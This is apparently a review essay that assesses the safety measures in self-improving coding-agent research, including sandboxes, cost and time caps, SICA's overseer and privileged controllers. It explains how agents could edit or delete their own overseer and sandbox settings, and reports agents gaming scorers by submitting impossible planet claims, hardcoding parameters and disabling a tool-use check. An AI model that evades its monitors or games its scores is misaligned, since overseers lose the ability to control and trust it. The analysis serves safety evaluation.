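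Self-modification also went wrong by accident. Performance dropped temporarily in 92 of 100 trials on the math problems and ended below its starting point in 14. In four trials the agent stopped unexpectedly, typically because it had damaged the code for improving itself. Such a mistake could just as easily break a safety check inside the agent's main loop.

On a project page for the conference version, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that the system keeps improvements and rolls back regressions. A rollback protects the agent's performance but doesn't restore deleted files.

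### Proposed safeguards

In their ethics statement, Yin and colleagues warn that self-modification may lead to unpredictable behavior and harmful results. They propose that modifications "should occur in an isolated sandbox" and that clear rules should limit their scope. Elsewhere they write that fully self-modifying agents will require human oversight as models become more capable.

The paper's method and experiment sections don't report using either safeguard, so both get the grade "recommended". The paper also doesn't mention network limits or human review of the code. The team may have run everything in a container, but readers who want to repeat the work learn only that the paper recommends a sandbox.

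The proposals differ in how well they fit the project. Rules that limit modification conflict with its main attraction, that the agent can change anything, including how it changes itself. Yin and colleagues even suggest letting the agent retrain its own language model in future work. A sandbox avoids this conflict because the whole process could run in a container where the agent is free to rewrite every line, and the experiment would hardly change. That would protect the host's files, provided the container has no access to them, but the scores would still need a separate process.

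## What did SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine do?

Gödel Agent rewrote itself while it worked on math and reading questions. In 2025, SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine tried the same idea with full coding agents, which open files, run shell commands and fix bugs in real software. A coding agent can edit its own source code as it would any other software, so the agent that takes the tests can also write the next version.

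*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a system called SICA. In each iteration, a controller tests the newest agent on several benchmarks and stores the results in an archive. The agent with the best results so far then looks through the archive, chooses an improvement and edits the code to produce the next agent. The main run lasted 15 iterations and cost about $7,000 in model calls. The success rate rose from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had screened for solvable tasks.

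### A price and a clock

To decide which agent is best, Robeyns and colleagues combine its benchmark score $p$, which runs from 0 to 1, with its cost $c$ in dollars and its running time $t$ in seconds:

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{300}\right)\right).$$

After 300 seconds on a problem, the controller cancels the agent and halves its utility.

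The first agent spent an average of $1.91 and 130.2 seconds per problem. If it solves a problem at that price and speed, its utility is

$$0.5 + 0.25(1-0.191) + 0.25(1-0.434) \approx 0.84.$$

An agent that fails at the same price and speed gets 0.34. An agent that has a correct answer but runs out of time loses the whole time bonus and then half of the rest, which leaves 0.35, about the same as for a wrong answer given in time.

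An agent that gives up immediately, at no cost, gets a utility of 0.5. On SWE-bench alone, the first agent's utility would be lower, about 0.43, given its 17% success rate and these average costs. Across all four benchmarks it solved about half the problems, which raises its utility to about 0.59, and there is no sign that SICA ever learned to quit. But the example shows that a resource limit inside a score, unlike one that only stops a program, also changes which agents the search prefers.

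The 300-second timeout counts as "described". The $10 cap is harder to grade. In the formula, it only limits the penalty, so an agent that spends $50 on a problem incurs the same penalty as one that spends $10. Robeyns and colleagues also mention "per-problem cost limits" that may have lowered the early benchmark scores. This suggests that the controller stopped agents that overspent, but they don't explain how.

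Neither limit seems to cover the step in which the agent edits its own code. Robeyns and colleagues say this step can take about an hour but report no maximum. An example in their appendix lasted 617 seconds, twice the timeout. A limit would matter most here because the agent has a shell and a mistake in its edits carries over into later versions.

### The overseer

SICA's most unusual safeguard is a second language model, the overseer, which monitors the agent while it works. The overseer runs in a parallel thread, and the program calls it every 30 seconds by default and after key events. Each time, it receives a diagram of which sub-agent called which, and the stream of messages, tool calls and results. It can send a message to a running agent or, in serious cases, cancel that agent.

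Most of the overseer's prompt is about progress. The overseer must look for agents that repeat themselves, waste resources or stray from their instructions. It must warn an agent at least once before canceling it, and it should cancel sparingly because a replacement often has to start from scratch. In the sample judgment that Robeyns and colleagues print, the overseer cancels a sub-agent that kept looping while trying to install a program. An agent that was steadily deleting the wrong files might pass these checks. Robeyns and colleagues note that users can add other grounds for cancellation and run the overseer on a different model from the agent.

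Even with better instructions, the overseer would be too slow to prevent damage. In the published traces, most shell commands finish in half a second or less, so a deletion would be over long before the next scheduled check. With the required warning, a cancellation could take up to a minute at the default interval. The program also shortens long content before passing the record to the overseer, so it could cut a harmful line from a long script. The overseer is useful against an agent that has been stuck for two minutes, which is mainly what its designers wanted it for.

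The overseer is also part of the program that the agent rewrites. Robeyns and colleagues state that the "oversight mechanisms were all amenable to self-improvement", along with the tools and sub-agents. The agent could therefore lengthen the 30-second interval, make the overseer's prompt less strict or delete the overseer. If the overseer's calls count toward an agent's cost, deleting it would also raise the agent's utility. STOP's budgets were vulnerable in the same way.

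There is no evidence that this happened in SICA. Robeyns and colleagues list 14 changes the agent made during the main run, and judging by their descriptions, none concerns the overseer. They deal with editing files, finding symbols in code and similar tasks. But 14 changes from a single run are a small sample, and they don't show whether the agent would change the overseer in a longer search.

### Observability without isolation

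In their safety section, Robeyns and colleagues rely on two mechanisms. One is observability, which they describe as people overseeing every aspect of the system. This includes the overseer and a web page where people can follow the agent's reasoning, actions and calls to sub-agents as they happen.

The web page is "described", but its use during the experiment is only "asserted", because the paper doesn't specify who watched or how often. The experiment included 50 problems each from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. At the average times reported for the 16 agents, watching the work on just these 100 problems would have meant following about 56 hours of activity, some of which may have run in parallel.

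Robeyns and colleagues consider observability a strong safeguard for SICA because the search doesn't change the model's weights. A model trained during the search might learn to hide messages in its written reasoning, which they think is difficult, though not impossible, for a model with fixed weights. They call observability alone "clearly inadequate" for systems that retrain the model. Their argument is reasonable for deliberate concealment, but observability does little to prevent accidents, since even an observer who can read every step sees a mistaken deletion only once the command has started.

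They also argue that changes to the scaffold can bring only limited gains, and cite an experiment on math and science questions that produced little improvement. But the reasoning model o3-mini already scored 87% and 79% on those questions by itself, which left little room to improve. SWE-bench better measures what an agent can do on a computer, and the success rate there tripled.

The other mechanism is evaluation. Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests to the benchmarks, so that an agent has to pass them before it writes the next version. They did not do this in the experiments, so the measure is "recommended". Its effect would depend on how the test results were used to select agents. If a safety benchmark were one of five with equal weight, an agent that failed it completely would lose at most $0.5 \times \frac{1}{5} = 0.1$ in utility, and could make this up by gaining 25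 percentage points on each of the other four. A separate pass-or-fail rule would prevent this. Either way, the controller has to run the agent to test it, so the tests would need a sandbox too.

The safety section doesn't mention a sandbox, and neither does the rest of the paper.

### The container in SICA's README

SICA's code repository includes a prominent instruction to "always run the agent in the provided Docker container", according to Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent*, an index entry that reproduces the README. The stated reason is that the agent can execute shell commands, and the container offers "some isolation" against accidental changes to the user's files. The repository also lists a Dockerfile, the recipe for building the container, in a folder called `sandbox`.

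This is the reverse of ADAS, where Hu and colleagues reported containers in the paper but gave no setup for one in their README. The SICA team very likely used its own container, since the README firmly instructs users to use it, but neither document states that the published experiments ran inside it. For the container, the paper's grade is therefore "silent" and the README's is "recommended". The README's grade is slightly too low, because users receive a working container along with the advice.

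The README also shows some gaps in the container's isolation. The agent's working directory corresponds to a folder on the host, so files it creates there appear on the user's machine. The user's access keys for model providers are available inside the container, where an agent with a shell could presumably read them. The README gives no figures for memory, storage or the number of processes.

The directory listing confirms that the agent could reach the folders for oversight, the web server and the benchmarks, which all sit inside its own source code. Only the script that runs the loop, `runner.py`, is outside. A container around all of this doesn't protect the overseer from the agent. It is unclear from the README whether the runner scored each new agent with the original benchmark code or with the agent's own copy.

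### How the Darwin Gödel Machine breeds agents

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach to reporting. It claims that everything ran in a sandbox but gives almost no figures for the sandbox's limits. Three of the five researchers had also written the ADAS paper.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) begins with one coding agent, which has tools for running shell commands and editing files. The controller selects a parent from an archive of agents. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the logs of the parent's test runs and describes one possible improvement in a bug report. The parent then implements the improvement in a copy of its own code. This copy becomes a new agent, which the controller tests. The search ran for 80 iterations and produced one agent in each.

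To save money, Zhang and colleagues tested the agents in stages. On SWE-bench, every new agent first got 10 tasks, mainly to find out whether it could still edit code. Those that could got 50 more. An agent that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive got another 140, for a total of 200. Only 51.3% of the generated agents could still edit code, or about 41 of 80, so the first two stages alone came to roughly

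$$80 \times 10 + 41 \times 50 = 2{,}850 \text{ task runs.}$$

The search took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. The best agent solved 50% of its tasks, compared with 20% for the first. Zhang and colleagues also ran the search on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, where success on the full set rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The staging had a side benefit for containment, because the controller ran most broken agents only 10 times instead of 60. It doesn't replace a sandbox, however, because the controller can detect a broken agent only by running it.

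SICA always builds on its best agent, whereas DGM draws parents at random, with weights that favor good scores and few offspring. An agent that solves a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ children that can still edit code gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n}.$$

An agent scoring 50% with no children has a weight of 0.5, and one scoring 20%, also with no children, has about 0.047. Once the better agent has nine children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are almost equally likely to be chosen. The search did better with this weighting. When Zhang and colleagues made DGM always pick the top agent, as SICA does, it reached only 39.7% on SWE-bench. However, as in MaMa, a careless agent always keeps some chance of being chosen.

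### Two statements of the same safeguards

Zhang and colleagues describe their precautions in a safety discussion and again in an ethics statement written for the ICLR conference. The ethics statement goes further on several points.

| | Safety discussion | Ethics statement |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Sandboxes for all agent runs and self-modification, "limiting" effects on the host | Sandboxes for all agents, with "no ability to modify the host environment" |
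| Time | A strict limit on each execution | Strict limits |
| Other resources | No mention | Strict limits |
| Network | No mention | Limited access |
| Code open to change | The agent's own Python code | The agent's own Python code "and evaluation harnesses" |
| Records | An archive that traces every agent's ancestry | A complete archive that also allows rollback |
| Use outside the experiment | No mention | None in real development environments |

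The sandbox claim has the right scope because it covers both the test runs and self-modification, when the agent issues commands to rewrite itself. But it is only "asserted", because neither statement specifies the type of sandbox or the directories that the agents could write to.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* probably ran its agents in Docker containers. In the repository's setup instructions, Zhang and colleagues ask users to check that Docker works before starting the search, but this isn't conclusive because SWE-bench's evaluation software can use Docker for its own tests. They also have users start the controller, `DGM_outer.py`, from an ordinary Python environment on the host, so it would run outside any container that holds the agents. The README contains no memory, processor or storage limits.

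The earlier wording, that sandboxes limit the agents' ability to affect the host, is more accurate than "no ability to modify the host". A container shares the host's kernel, so it cannot rule out changes to the host. The controller also has to copy each new agent's code out of the sandbox to save it and run it later.

The time limits have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues call them strict but don't give their length in either statement, in the README or in the appendix on model settings, so readers have to search the source code for it. The limits could be long, since a two-week search with two iterations running in parallel leaves an average of about 8.4 hours for each pair of agents, including all their tests. Mintlify documentation for a successor system's code lists six hours for a "DGM coding agent run", though the original setting may have been different.

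The diagnosis prompt contains a request with a similar purpose. It tells o1 that the agent's code should not contain `while True` loops, because the agent could get stuck. Like the comment beside STOP's sandbox setting, the prompt cannot enforce this.

### What the agents could change

Zhang and colleagues also count DGM's narrow scope as a safeguard, since the agents only change their own Python code and only to improve on coding benchmarks. This restricts the purpose of the changes much more than their possible effects, because every agent starts with a shell and can write any Python code. For example, a new tool for editing files would serve the permitted purpose but could still damage files through a bug.

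A firmer restriction prevents the agents from changing the search itself. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stay fixed, as do the weights of the language models. Zhang and colleagues say they kept the search fixed because their computing budget was limited, and they propose letting agents modify it in future work. The restriction helped to contain the agents, but containment wasn't the reason for it, and it could disappear once computing gets cheaper.

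The ethics statement's mention of an evaluation harness, the software that runs the tests and calculates the score, makes it less clear what the agents could edit. If they could edit the harness, they could raise their scores without solving anything. The phrase may be loose wording for a project that involves both agent code and evaluation software. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues define self-improvement as changing the agent's own code. The diagnosis prompt lists the agent's main file and its folders for tools, prompts and utilities, but no benchmark software.

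Even so, the boundary between agent and evaluation isn't completely clear. In the published changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent, the main file imports functions with names like `get_report_score` from the agent's utilities folder. These functions may only help the agent compare its own attempts, and their presence doesn't show that an agent could change its official score. A list of read-only folders would have settled the question, but readers have to infer the answer from fragments of code.

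### Oversight without approval

In the paper's abstract, which the ICLR listing of *Darwin Gödel Machine* repeats, Zhang and colleagues name "human oversight" among their precautions. Sakana AI, which took part in the research, similarly claims in its blog post *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that everything happened under human supervision and with strict limits on web access. But in an appendix on future work, Zhang and colleagues write that the system evaluates its modifications "without any human intervention".

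These statements are compatible if people watched the search and read its records but didn't have to approve changes before they ran. The published algorithm also has no step for a person. The parent modifies its code, the controller tests the result, and a working child enters the archive. So only the sandbox can protect the host from the first harmful command.

Reviewers who find a bad change after the search can use the archive to trace it to the agent that introduced it and to every descendant that inherited it. Zhang and colleagues also provide a public folder with all the model output from the paper's experiments, which is more than most teams in this field offer. However, the archive includes only agents that can still edit code. This excludes nearly half of those generated on SWE-bench, and a safety reviewer would particularly want to see agents that broke their own code. The public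 logs may cover the excluded agents.

The ethics statement mentions rollback, which people could do with the archive. The published algorithm adds agents to the archive but has no step for removing them.

### No evidence of harm

Zhang and colleagues report finding "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" in the generated agents and say the modifications focused "primarily" on coding ability. Sakana AI instead wrote "solely" in its post, based on the team's reviews of the changes.

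The finding is based on people reading code and logs. Zhang and colleagues say they monitored performance and code changes. They describe one manual inspection, in which they looked through the logs and modifications for signs that agents had memorized solutions and found none. They checked because the diagnosis prompt for SWE-bench includes the private tests that decide whether a solution is correct, so o1 could have leaked answers into its suggestions.

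The best agent from the SWE-bench search solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, about twice the first agent's 14.2%. Memorized SWE-bench answers would not have helped on Polyglot, so this is good evidence against memorization. It is weak evidence about harm, because an agent could be better at coding in general and still be careless with files.

For the broader claim, Zhang and colleagues don't report how many changes or logs they read, who read them or what would have counted as harmful. They evidently did not put gaming a score in that category, since they document an agent that disabled a check for made-up tool use. Reading all 80 code changes from the SWE-bench search would be quite feasible. The thousands of task logs are another matter, and a reader could judge the finding much better with a number. If the team had checked 100 randomly chosen runs and found no harm, for example, they could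 have ruled out a harm rate above

$$1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 3\%$$

with 95% confidence. That would still allow for about 85 harmful runs among the 2,850. Zelikman and colleagues' text search in STOP was crude, but it covered a known number of programs and another team could repeat it.

The finding is still plausible. The agents fixed bugs in open-source projects and improved their own editing tools, and there was no obvious reason to expect malicious behavior from the models behind them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini.

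### How far the assurance extends

Zhang and colleagues warn that selecting only for benchmark scores could introduce security holes, that misaligned behavior could grow from one generation to the next, and that the code could become too complex for people to understand. As one remedy, they recommend a part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest and that the agents can't modify, but DGM doesn't include one. SICA's overseer can halt an agent but isn't protected from modification by the agents.

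In an appendix on safety, they go beyond the finding of no harm and say they are confident that their work "was never unsafe", though scaled-up versions could be unsafe. They leave open what would count as safe AI and call for a discussion that includes people outside the field. They see good arguments both that such systems will do tremendous good and that they will do tremendous harm.

Zhang and colleagues' confidence in the safety of their own experiment depends partly on the models they used, since they credit both the sandbox and "the current limitations of frontier" models. As with ADAS, a team using a stronger model would have to argue again that its experiment was safe. Zhang and colleagues don't say how capable a model, or how large a search, would make their precautions inadequate.

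## Which safeguards and warnings passed on to later systems?

The public code of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) gave other teams a working self-improving agent to build on. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) used it to build their own system, HGM, and in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* they thank Jenny Zhang and Shengran Hu, two of DGM's creators, for sharing their implementation experience. Safety practices may therefore have passed between teams through code or conversation without appearing in a paper.

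### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

HGM's agents can edit the same thing as DGM's, namely their own scaffold. The difference lies in how the controller searches. An agent's own score turned out to be a poor guide to how good its descendants would become, so HGM's controller looks at the agent's clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. If the members of agent $a$'s clade have together passed $n_s^C(a)$ tests and failed $n_f^C(a)$, the controller estimates the agent's promise as

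$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{n_s^C(a)}{n_s^C(a)+n_f^C(a)}.$$

On 60 SWE-bench tasks, this type of estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the best score among an agent's descendants, compared with 0.29 for the score that DGM uses. But selection still depends only on test results, so a careless agent whose descendants score well will get more descendants.

The controller creates a new agent whenever $N^{0.6}$ is at least the number of existing agents, where $N$ is the number of task runs so far. The standard searches had 800 task runs and the largest had 8,000, which comes to about

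$$800^{0.6} \approx 55 \quad\text{and}\quad 8{,}000^{0.6} \approx 220 \text{ agents.}$$

A person could read 55 code changes, and perhaps 220, but not before they run, because the controller starts the next step as soon as a processor finishes one.

In their ethics statement, Wang and colleagues say they used a "safe, fully sandboxed environment" to keep self-modifications from affecting anything outside the experiment. We class this claim as "asserted" because they don't specify the type of sandbox, its file access or its network rules. They probably used Docker, given where their code came from.

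Their time limits are "described", and more precisely than DGM's. Each agent run could take up to one hour. They raised the limit to five hours for the largest search to avoid eliminating strong agents that needed more time. They also limited the length of an agent's exchange with its model but gave no figure. Both limits appear in their list of changes to the initial agent, so it is unclear whether later agents could edit them.

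The comparison with SICA shows why such limits are useful. When Wang and colleagues ran SICA on the same SWE-bench tasks, it got stuck after 360 of its 800 task runs because it kept sending overly long queries to its model.

Wang and colleagues also read code changes by hand, apparently out of scientific interest rather than to approve agents. One agent had rewritten itself to make several self-modifications in response to a single instruction. The theory behind HGM assumes that each self-modification uses one unit of the budget, but this agent could make several with one unit, limited only by time. Other agents saved records of their changes inside the code they were changing, which produced records of changes to records of changes. Wang and colleagues found these files "mind-bending" to read. Human review is less reliable if the people who built the system struggle to follow its edits.

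### Hyperagents

Jenny Zhang, the first author of the DGM paper, also led *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In DGM, a separate model proposed each improvement from a fixed prompt, and the agent could not edit that step. A hyperagent is one program containing both the agent that solves tasks and the meta agent that writes the next version, and it can edit all of its own code. The first meta agent's whole instruction is to "modify any part of the codebase" at a given location.

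The editable parts include prompts, tools, memory, logging, error handling and the number of model calls. The evaluation software, task data, language model and number of iterations stay fixed, as does the rule for choosing parents, except in one side experiment. In the DGM paper, Zhang and her co-authors attributed their fixed search procedure to a limited computing budget. Zhang and colleagues now give safety as one reason, along with preventing agents from gaming the evaluation and keeping runs comparable. However, they also propose making more of the system editable in future work, "down to its execution environment and eventually its hardware". The execution environment includes the sandbox.

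The side experiment let the newest agent rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The best agents reached an average test score of 0.491, compared with 0.428 when the choice stayed random and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. With five runs per method, none of the differences was statistically significant, so there is no evidence so far that letting agents rewrite this rule helps.

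The evidence for an editable meta agent is stronger but not overwhelming. In predicting which research papers a conference would accept, the full system reached a median accuracy of 71%, while a version whose meta agent never changed stayed at 0%. Part of that gap arose because the initial agent didn't give its answers in the required format. DGM reached 59% after people adapted its fixed instruction step to the new tasks by hand, which was not significantly different from the full system's result. A team that wants to prevent the agent from editing this step may therefore lose little accuracy if it is willing to adapt the step by hand.

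Zhang and colleagues report their safeguards in more detail than the DGM paper does. They ran generated code in Docker containers with a restricted workspace, no general access to outside networks, and limits on time, memory and computation. The container counts as "described", but the limits are closer to "asserted" because the safety discussion gives no figures for them. The time limit matters most because agents can make any number of model calls within an iteration, so a cap on iterations doesn't limit the number of calls.

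Zhang and colleagues also published logs of all prompts, tool calls, code changes and failures. These logs would let outsiders look for harmful behavior even in agents that didn't work. But a hyperagent can edit the logging, so the logs' value depends on whether the controller keeps its own copy, which the safety discussion doesn't specify.

Zhang and colleagues again only assert that human oversight was "maintained throughout all experiments". As in DGM, the published algorithm has no step at which a person approves a change. They concede that such systems could evolve faster than people can audit them, and that their safeguards may become "strained or infeasible" as the systems grow more capable.

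Some hyperagents also pass on notes along with their code. Without being told to, they built a memory file of what had worked, what had failed and what to try next, which later versions read before making changes. One agent noted that the previous change had made it accept 94% of papers, then corrected the prompt. The notes could help a human reviewer, but they can also pass on a bad idea after the code that produced it is gone.

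Researchers can also move whole meta agents to new projects. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents from runs on paper review and robotics and used them to build graders for math solutions. The median gain after 50 iterations was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Transferring only the task-solving part gave a gain of 0.10. The meta agent is therefore the part most worth reusing, and any flaw in it would affect every agent it writes in the new project.

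### The same warning for different systems

Zhang and colleagues put a four-sentence safety warning in the README for DGM's code and repeated it word for word in the README for Hyperagents. The ADAS team had also put a warning in its repository, and the ADAS paper already contained the central reasoning, that malice is highly unlikely but destructive accidents are possible.

The warning states that the repository runs "untrusted, model-generated code" and advises users to be aware of the risks. The first statement is useful because people tend to trust software from a well-known research group, and the group is vouching only for the part it wrote. In Hyperagents, the untrusted part is larger because it includes the program that writes the next agent.

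The third sentence calls overtly malicious actions "highly unlikely" under "our current settings and with the models we use". The ADAS paper made this judgment about agents that answered puzzles and exam questions. The DGM warning applies it to agents with a shell, and the Hyperagents warning applies it in the same words to agents that can also rewrite their own meta agent. The warning doesn't list the settings or models, so a user who switches to a newer model can't tell from it whether the reassurance still applies.

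The same sentence adds that the code "may still behave destructively" because of limits in the model's capability or alignment. This is the most important part for most users, since accidents can happen without bad intent. A concrete example, such as a deleted directory or a large bill, would make the warning easier to act on.

The warning's last sentence states that users "acknowledge and accept these risks" by using the repository, which shifts responsibility to them, though not necessarily in law. Many users may never see it. In DGM's README, the warning comes after the setup instructions and the command that starts the search, so someone who follows the page in order will have launched the program before reaching it.

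Users who read the warning learn that precautions are needed but not which ones, because it doesn't mention containers, network rules, time limits or a separate machine. Yet some of DGM's setup steps affect safety. Zhang and colleagues have users store their model access keys in a shell startup file, which makes the keys available to programs started from that shell. If Docker reports a permission error, users are told to add their account to the `docker` group. On a standard Linux installation, this makes the account nearly as powerful as an administrator's, because it can start a container with the host's whole disk attached. Neither step is unusual for research software, but on a laptop with private files, a line recommending a dedicated machine would do more good than the acceptance clause. SICA's README does include one specific precaution, an instruction to always use the container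 provided.

### The Mendel Gödel Machine

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on HGM's search method, and its agents still edit only their own scaffold. In HGM, an agent revises itself after reading the record of one failed task. The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) adds two alternatives. In "reaction-norm mutation", the agent compares its own records from two tasks to find a recurring weakness. In "cross-lineage hybridization", it studies how an agent from another branch of the family tree handled the same task, and adapts what that agent did better.

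Flaws are harder to trace with hybridization than in DGM's archive. A new agent is attached only to the branch of the agent that made the edit, even though a dangerous behavior may have come from another branch. To find the source, a reviewer would also need to know which record the editing agent had studied.

Performance is a reason to accept this. MGM raised accuracy on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%, but only to 74.6% without hybridization. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had the resources for only a few independent runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Each search on these tasks produced 24 new agents, few enough for a person to read every change, but Liu and colleagues don't mention anyone doing so in their ethics statement. They say they did no dedicated safety audit of the evolved agents.

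The same statement describes isolation more concretely than DGM's or HGM's. Self-modification and testing both ran in isolated containers with no network access and with the host's files mounted read-only, so the agents could still read the mounted files. These measures count as "described", although the statement doesn't name the container software or the mounted directories.

### Was there a protocol to follow?

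Liu and colleagues write that these measures follow "the safety protocol of prior archive-based self-improving agents". The table compares the teams' safety and ethics statements. HGM's time limits and inspections come from its appendices.

| | DGM | HGM | Hyperagents | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Sandbox, type not given | Sandbox, type not given | Docker containers | Containers |
| Host files | "No ability to modify" the host | No effect outside the experiment | Restricted workspace | Read-only mounts |
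| Network | Limited access | No mention | No general external access | No access |
| Time | Strict limits, no figures | One or five hours per run | Timeouts, no figures | No mention |
| People | Oversight | Read some code changes | Oversight | No mention of review during the search |

All the teams report some kind of sandbox, so the claim holds for isolation in general, but it doesn't hold for the details. MGM's statement includes read-only mounts and a complete network block, neither of which appears in the earlier statements. DGM's ethics statement promised that agents could not modify the host, and a read-only mount is one way to achieve part of that. MGM's statement omits time limits, which all three earlier teams reported.

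Liu and colleagues may have meant the earlier teams' code rather than their papers. HGM's code came from DGM's and could easily have included a container setup. But the earlier papers describe no shared list of settings for the protocol, only a common habit of sandboxing.

Their advice for later users is more specific than the repository warnings. They write that any use beyond sandboxed coding "requires a fresh review of the execution boundary", and they list the changes that concern them: access to production systems, to external programming interfaces, or to writable storage outside the containers. They describe the review as "recommended" and don't say who should carry it out or what would count as passing, but a user can still check a planned setup against the list.

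The list covers what an agent can reach but not which model runs it. Liu and colleagues promote evolving a scaffold with a small, cheap model and then reusing it with a stronger one. They evolved a scaffold with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and moved it to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where it solved 96.9% of the full Polyglot benchmark. Under their advice, switching models would not require a new review if the container stayed the same, even though the earlier teams' reassurances about malice depended on the models they had used.

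## Which systems place the limits outside the agent's reach?

Liu and colleagues' advice depends on the container staying in place while the agent changes. In earlier designs, limits didn't always stay in place. SICA's agent could edit its own overseer, and STOP's model could remove its sandbox setting. Several systems from 2026 avoid this by letting the agent edit only one marked part of the software and reserving the rest for a trusted controller.

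### Higher privilege than the agent

A limit is outside the agent's reach only if the program that enforces it has higher privilege than the agent. That program must be able to restrict or stop the agent, and the agent must have no way to stop or edit it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) states the rule in an appendix on containment, saying that "agent-controlled code must never be trusted to enforce its own sandbox". An agent can switch off a kill switch in its own program, or a firewall inside a virtual machine that it controls. The rule is much older than language models. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), sandboxing an agent is a case of the confinement problem, whose requirements computer scientists formalized half a century ago.

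The enforcer needs more privilege when the agent controls more of the system. In the worm experiments, the agent could act as the administrator of a virtual machine, so the researchers placed all enforcement on the host. They rejected containers because of the shared kernel, and access-control modules such as SELinux because these operate at the same privilege level as the software they restrict. The objection to these modules is weaker when a candidate agent has an ordinary user account, because the kernel has more privilege than the agent. The modules can therefore place the limits outside that agent's reach, even though they would not have done so in the worm experiments.

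The researchers also require a launch permit, which only partly meets their own standard. The agent must get the permit from a service on the host before it starts, which should prevent someone from accidentally starting it on a laptop. Two of the three tests behind the permit run inside the agent, where an edit could remove them. The third runs on the host and checks the network address the request came from. The researchers call the permit a safety mechanism against accidents and don't count it as a security boundary.

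### An explicit boundary around the candidate

*Evolution Under Fire* sets an unusually clear boundary by letting only the candidate's scaffold change. The benchmark, the tools, the scoring, the model that performs the tasks and the models that write the candidates all stay fixed.

One model diagnoses the parent agent's weaknesses. It can read and search the parent's code and logs through a catalog that offers no shell, network connection or way to write files. A second model submits a list of up to 256 file changes. The controller applies them to a copy of the parent, checks the result and seals it as read-only. Because the meta agent only submits text, it has no terminal commands that would need a sandbox.

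The controller loads each candidate in a separate worker process for every test episode, after applying a seccomp filter and Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts which files a process can open. The candidate can read its own package and Python's standard library, but it can't start other processes or threads. It also has no access keys, whereas an ADAS candidate normally ran inside a program that had one. Like a container, the worker still relies on the host's kernel.

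### One run of the Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), by an independent researcher, describes a system for research problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a smaller quantum circuit. The editable part, which Ganesan calls the genome, contains prompts, tools, notes from earlier runs and the meta agent's procedure. The controller, which Ganesan calls the kernel, keeps the scorers, private tests, archive, budget and rules for accepting edits, along with anything that would let the agent change its own grade.

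The controller selects an earlier solution to a problem and gives it to a proposer, an agent with up to about an hour to improve it. Each proposer gets a fresh sandbox, either a local Docker container or one from the cloud service Modal. The container's root file system is read-only. The controller mounts the genome and the public part of the task, but never its own code, the scorers, the private tests or any credentials.

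The controller checks the run's spending before every model call and ends the run once it reaches $4. Ganesan introduced this cap after one proposer spent $7.15 and pushed a session with a $10 budget to $13.88. Because the check comes before each call, a run can exceed the cap by up to the price of its last call, and one run that hit the cap cost $4.15.

When the proposer stops, the controller scores its solution in another fresh sandbox. The controller also keeps its own record of the agent's tool calls and ignores the agent's account of what it ran. The paper gives enough detail to grade the isolation and the cost cap as "described".

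Changes to the genome go through a separate process. The meta agent proposes one edit, and the controller rejects it before any test if it touches a file outside the genome, alters a controller file by even one byte, or changes more than 12 files. Otherwise, the controller compares the old and new versions on two sets of tasks, one of them held out. It accepts the edit if neither score drops by more than 0.03 and the new version costs at most 1.5 times as much as the old. But if the score rises by more than 0.3, the controller suspends the edit until a person reviews it, because a jump that large may come from a flaw in the scoring.

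So far, these rules have decided on only one edit, which added four pieces of advice to the agent's notes. It raised the score on the first set from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the held-out score at 1.000, but it cost 2.02 times as much, so the controller rejected it. The rule on large gains has never suspended anything. It could hardly have done so here, because scores run from 0 to 1 and the largest possible gain on either average was

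$$1 - 0.927 = 0.073.$$

The system would need harder test tasks or a lower threshold for this form of human review to matter.

All the discoveries in the paper came from the initial genome. The experiments therefore ran problem-solving agents in the sandbox but hardly tested the controls on self-modification. Ganesan saw no attempts to escape a sandbox or read hidden tests, but notes that nobody searched the logs systematically for them.

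### Protected scorers that were wrong

Keeping a scorer out of the agent's reach prevents tampering, but the scorer can still reward the wrong thing. Ganesan reports that two of the verifiers, the programs that check solutions, were exploitable for a full iteration before they were fixed.

One task was to find unknown planets in telescope data by looking for the small dips in a star's brightness when a planet passes in front of it. Proposers submitted dips of 500% to 1,200%, although nothing can block more than 100% of a star's light. After Ganesan tightened the rules, a proposer found that some types of claim still earned unlimited credit and submitted 240 claims of one such type. In another task, which rewarded small neural networks, proposers cut the official parameter count from five to one by writing the other four parameters into the program as constants.

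A hidden test offers little protection if it has the same flaw as the public scorer. When Ganesan rescored the first collection of planet claims under the stricter rules, the public score fell from 94.5 to 30.5 and the hidden score from 77.5 to 21.75. Across the fourteen main problems, 39 of 104 recorded runs beat the solution they started from. In eight of these, at least part of the gain came from a scorer that Ganesan later fixed.

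In two of the four incidents of this kind, the agents had described the loophole in their notes or final message. Ganesan concludes that reading these notes is an easy way to detect such problems. This form of human review takes much less time than reading all the code, but it depends on the agent disclosing the loophole.

### Approval without a person

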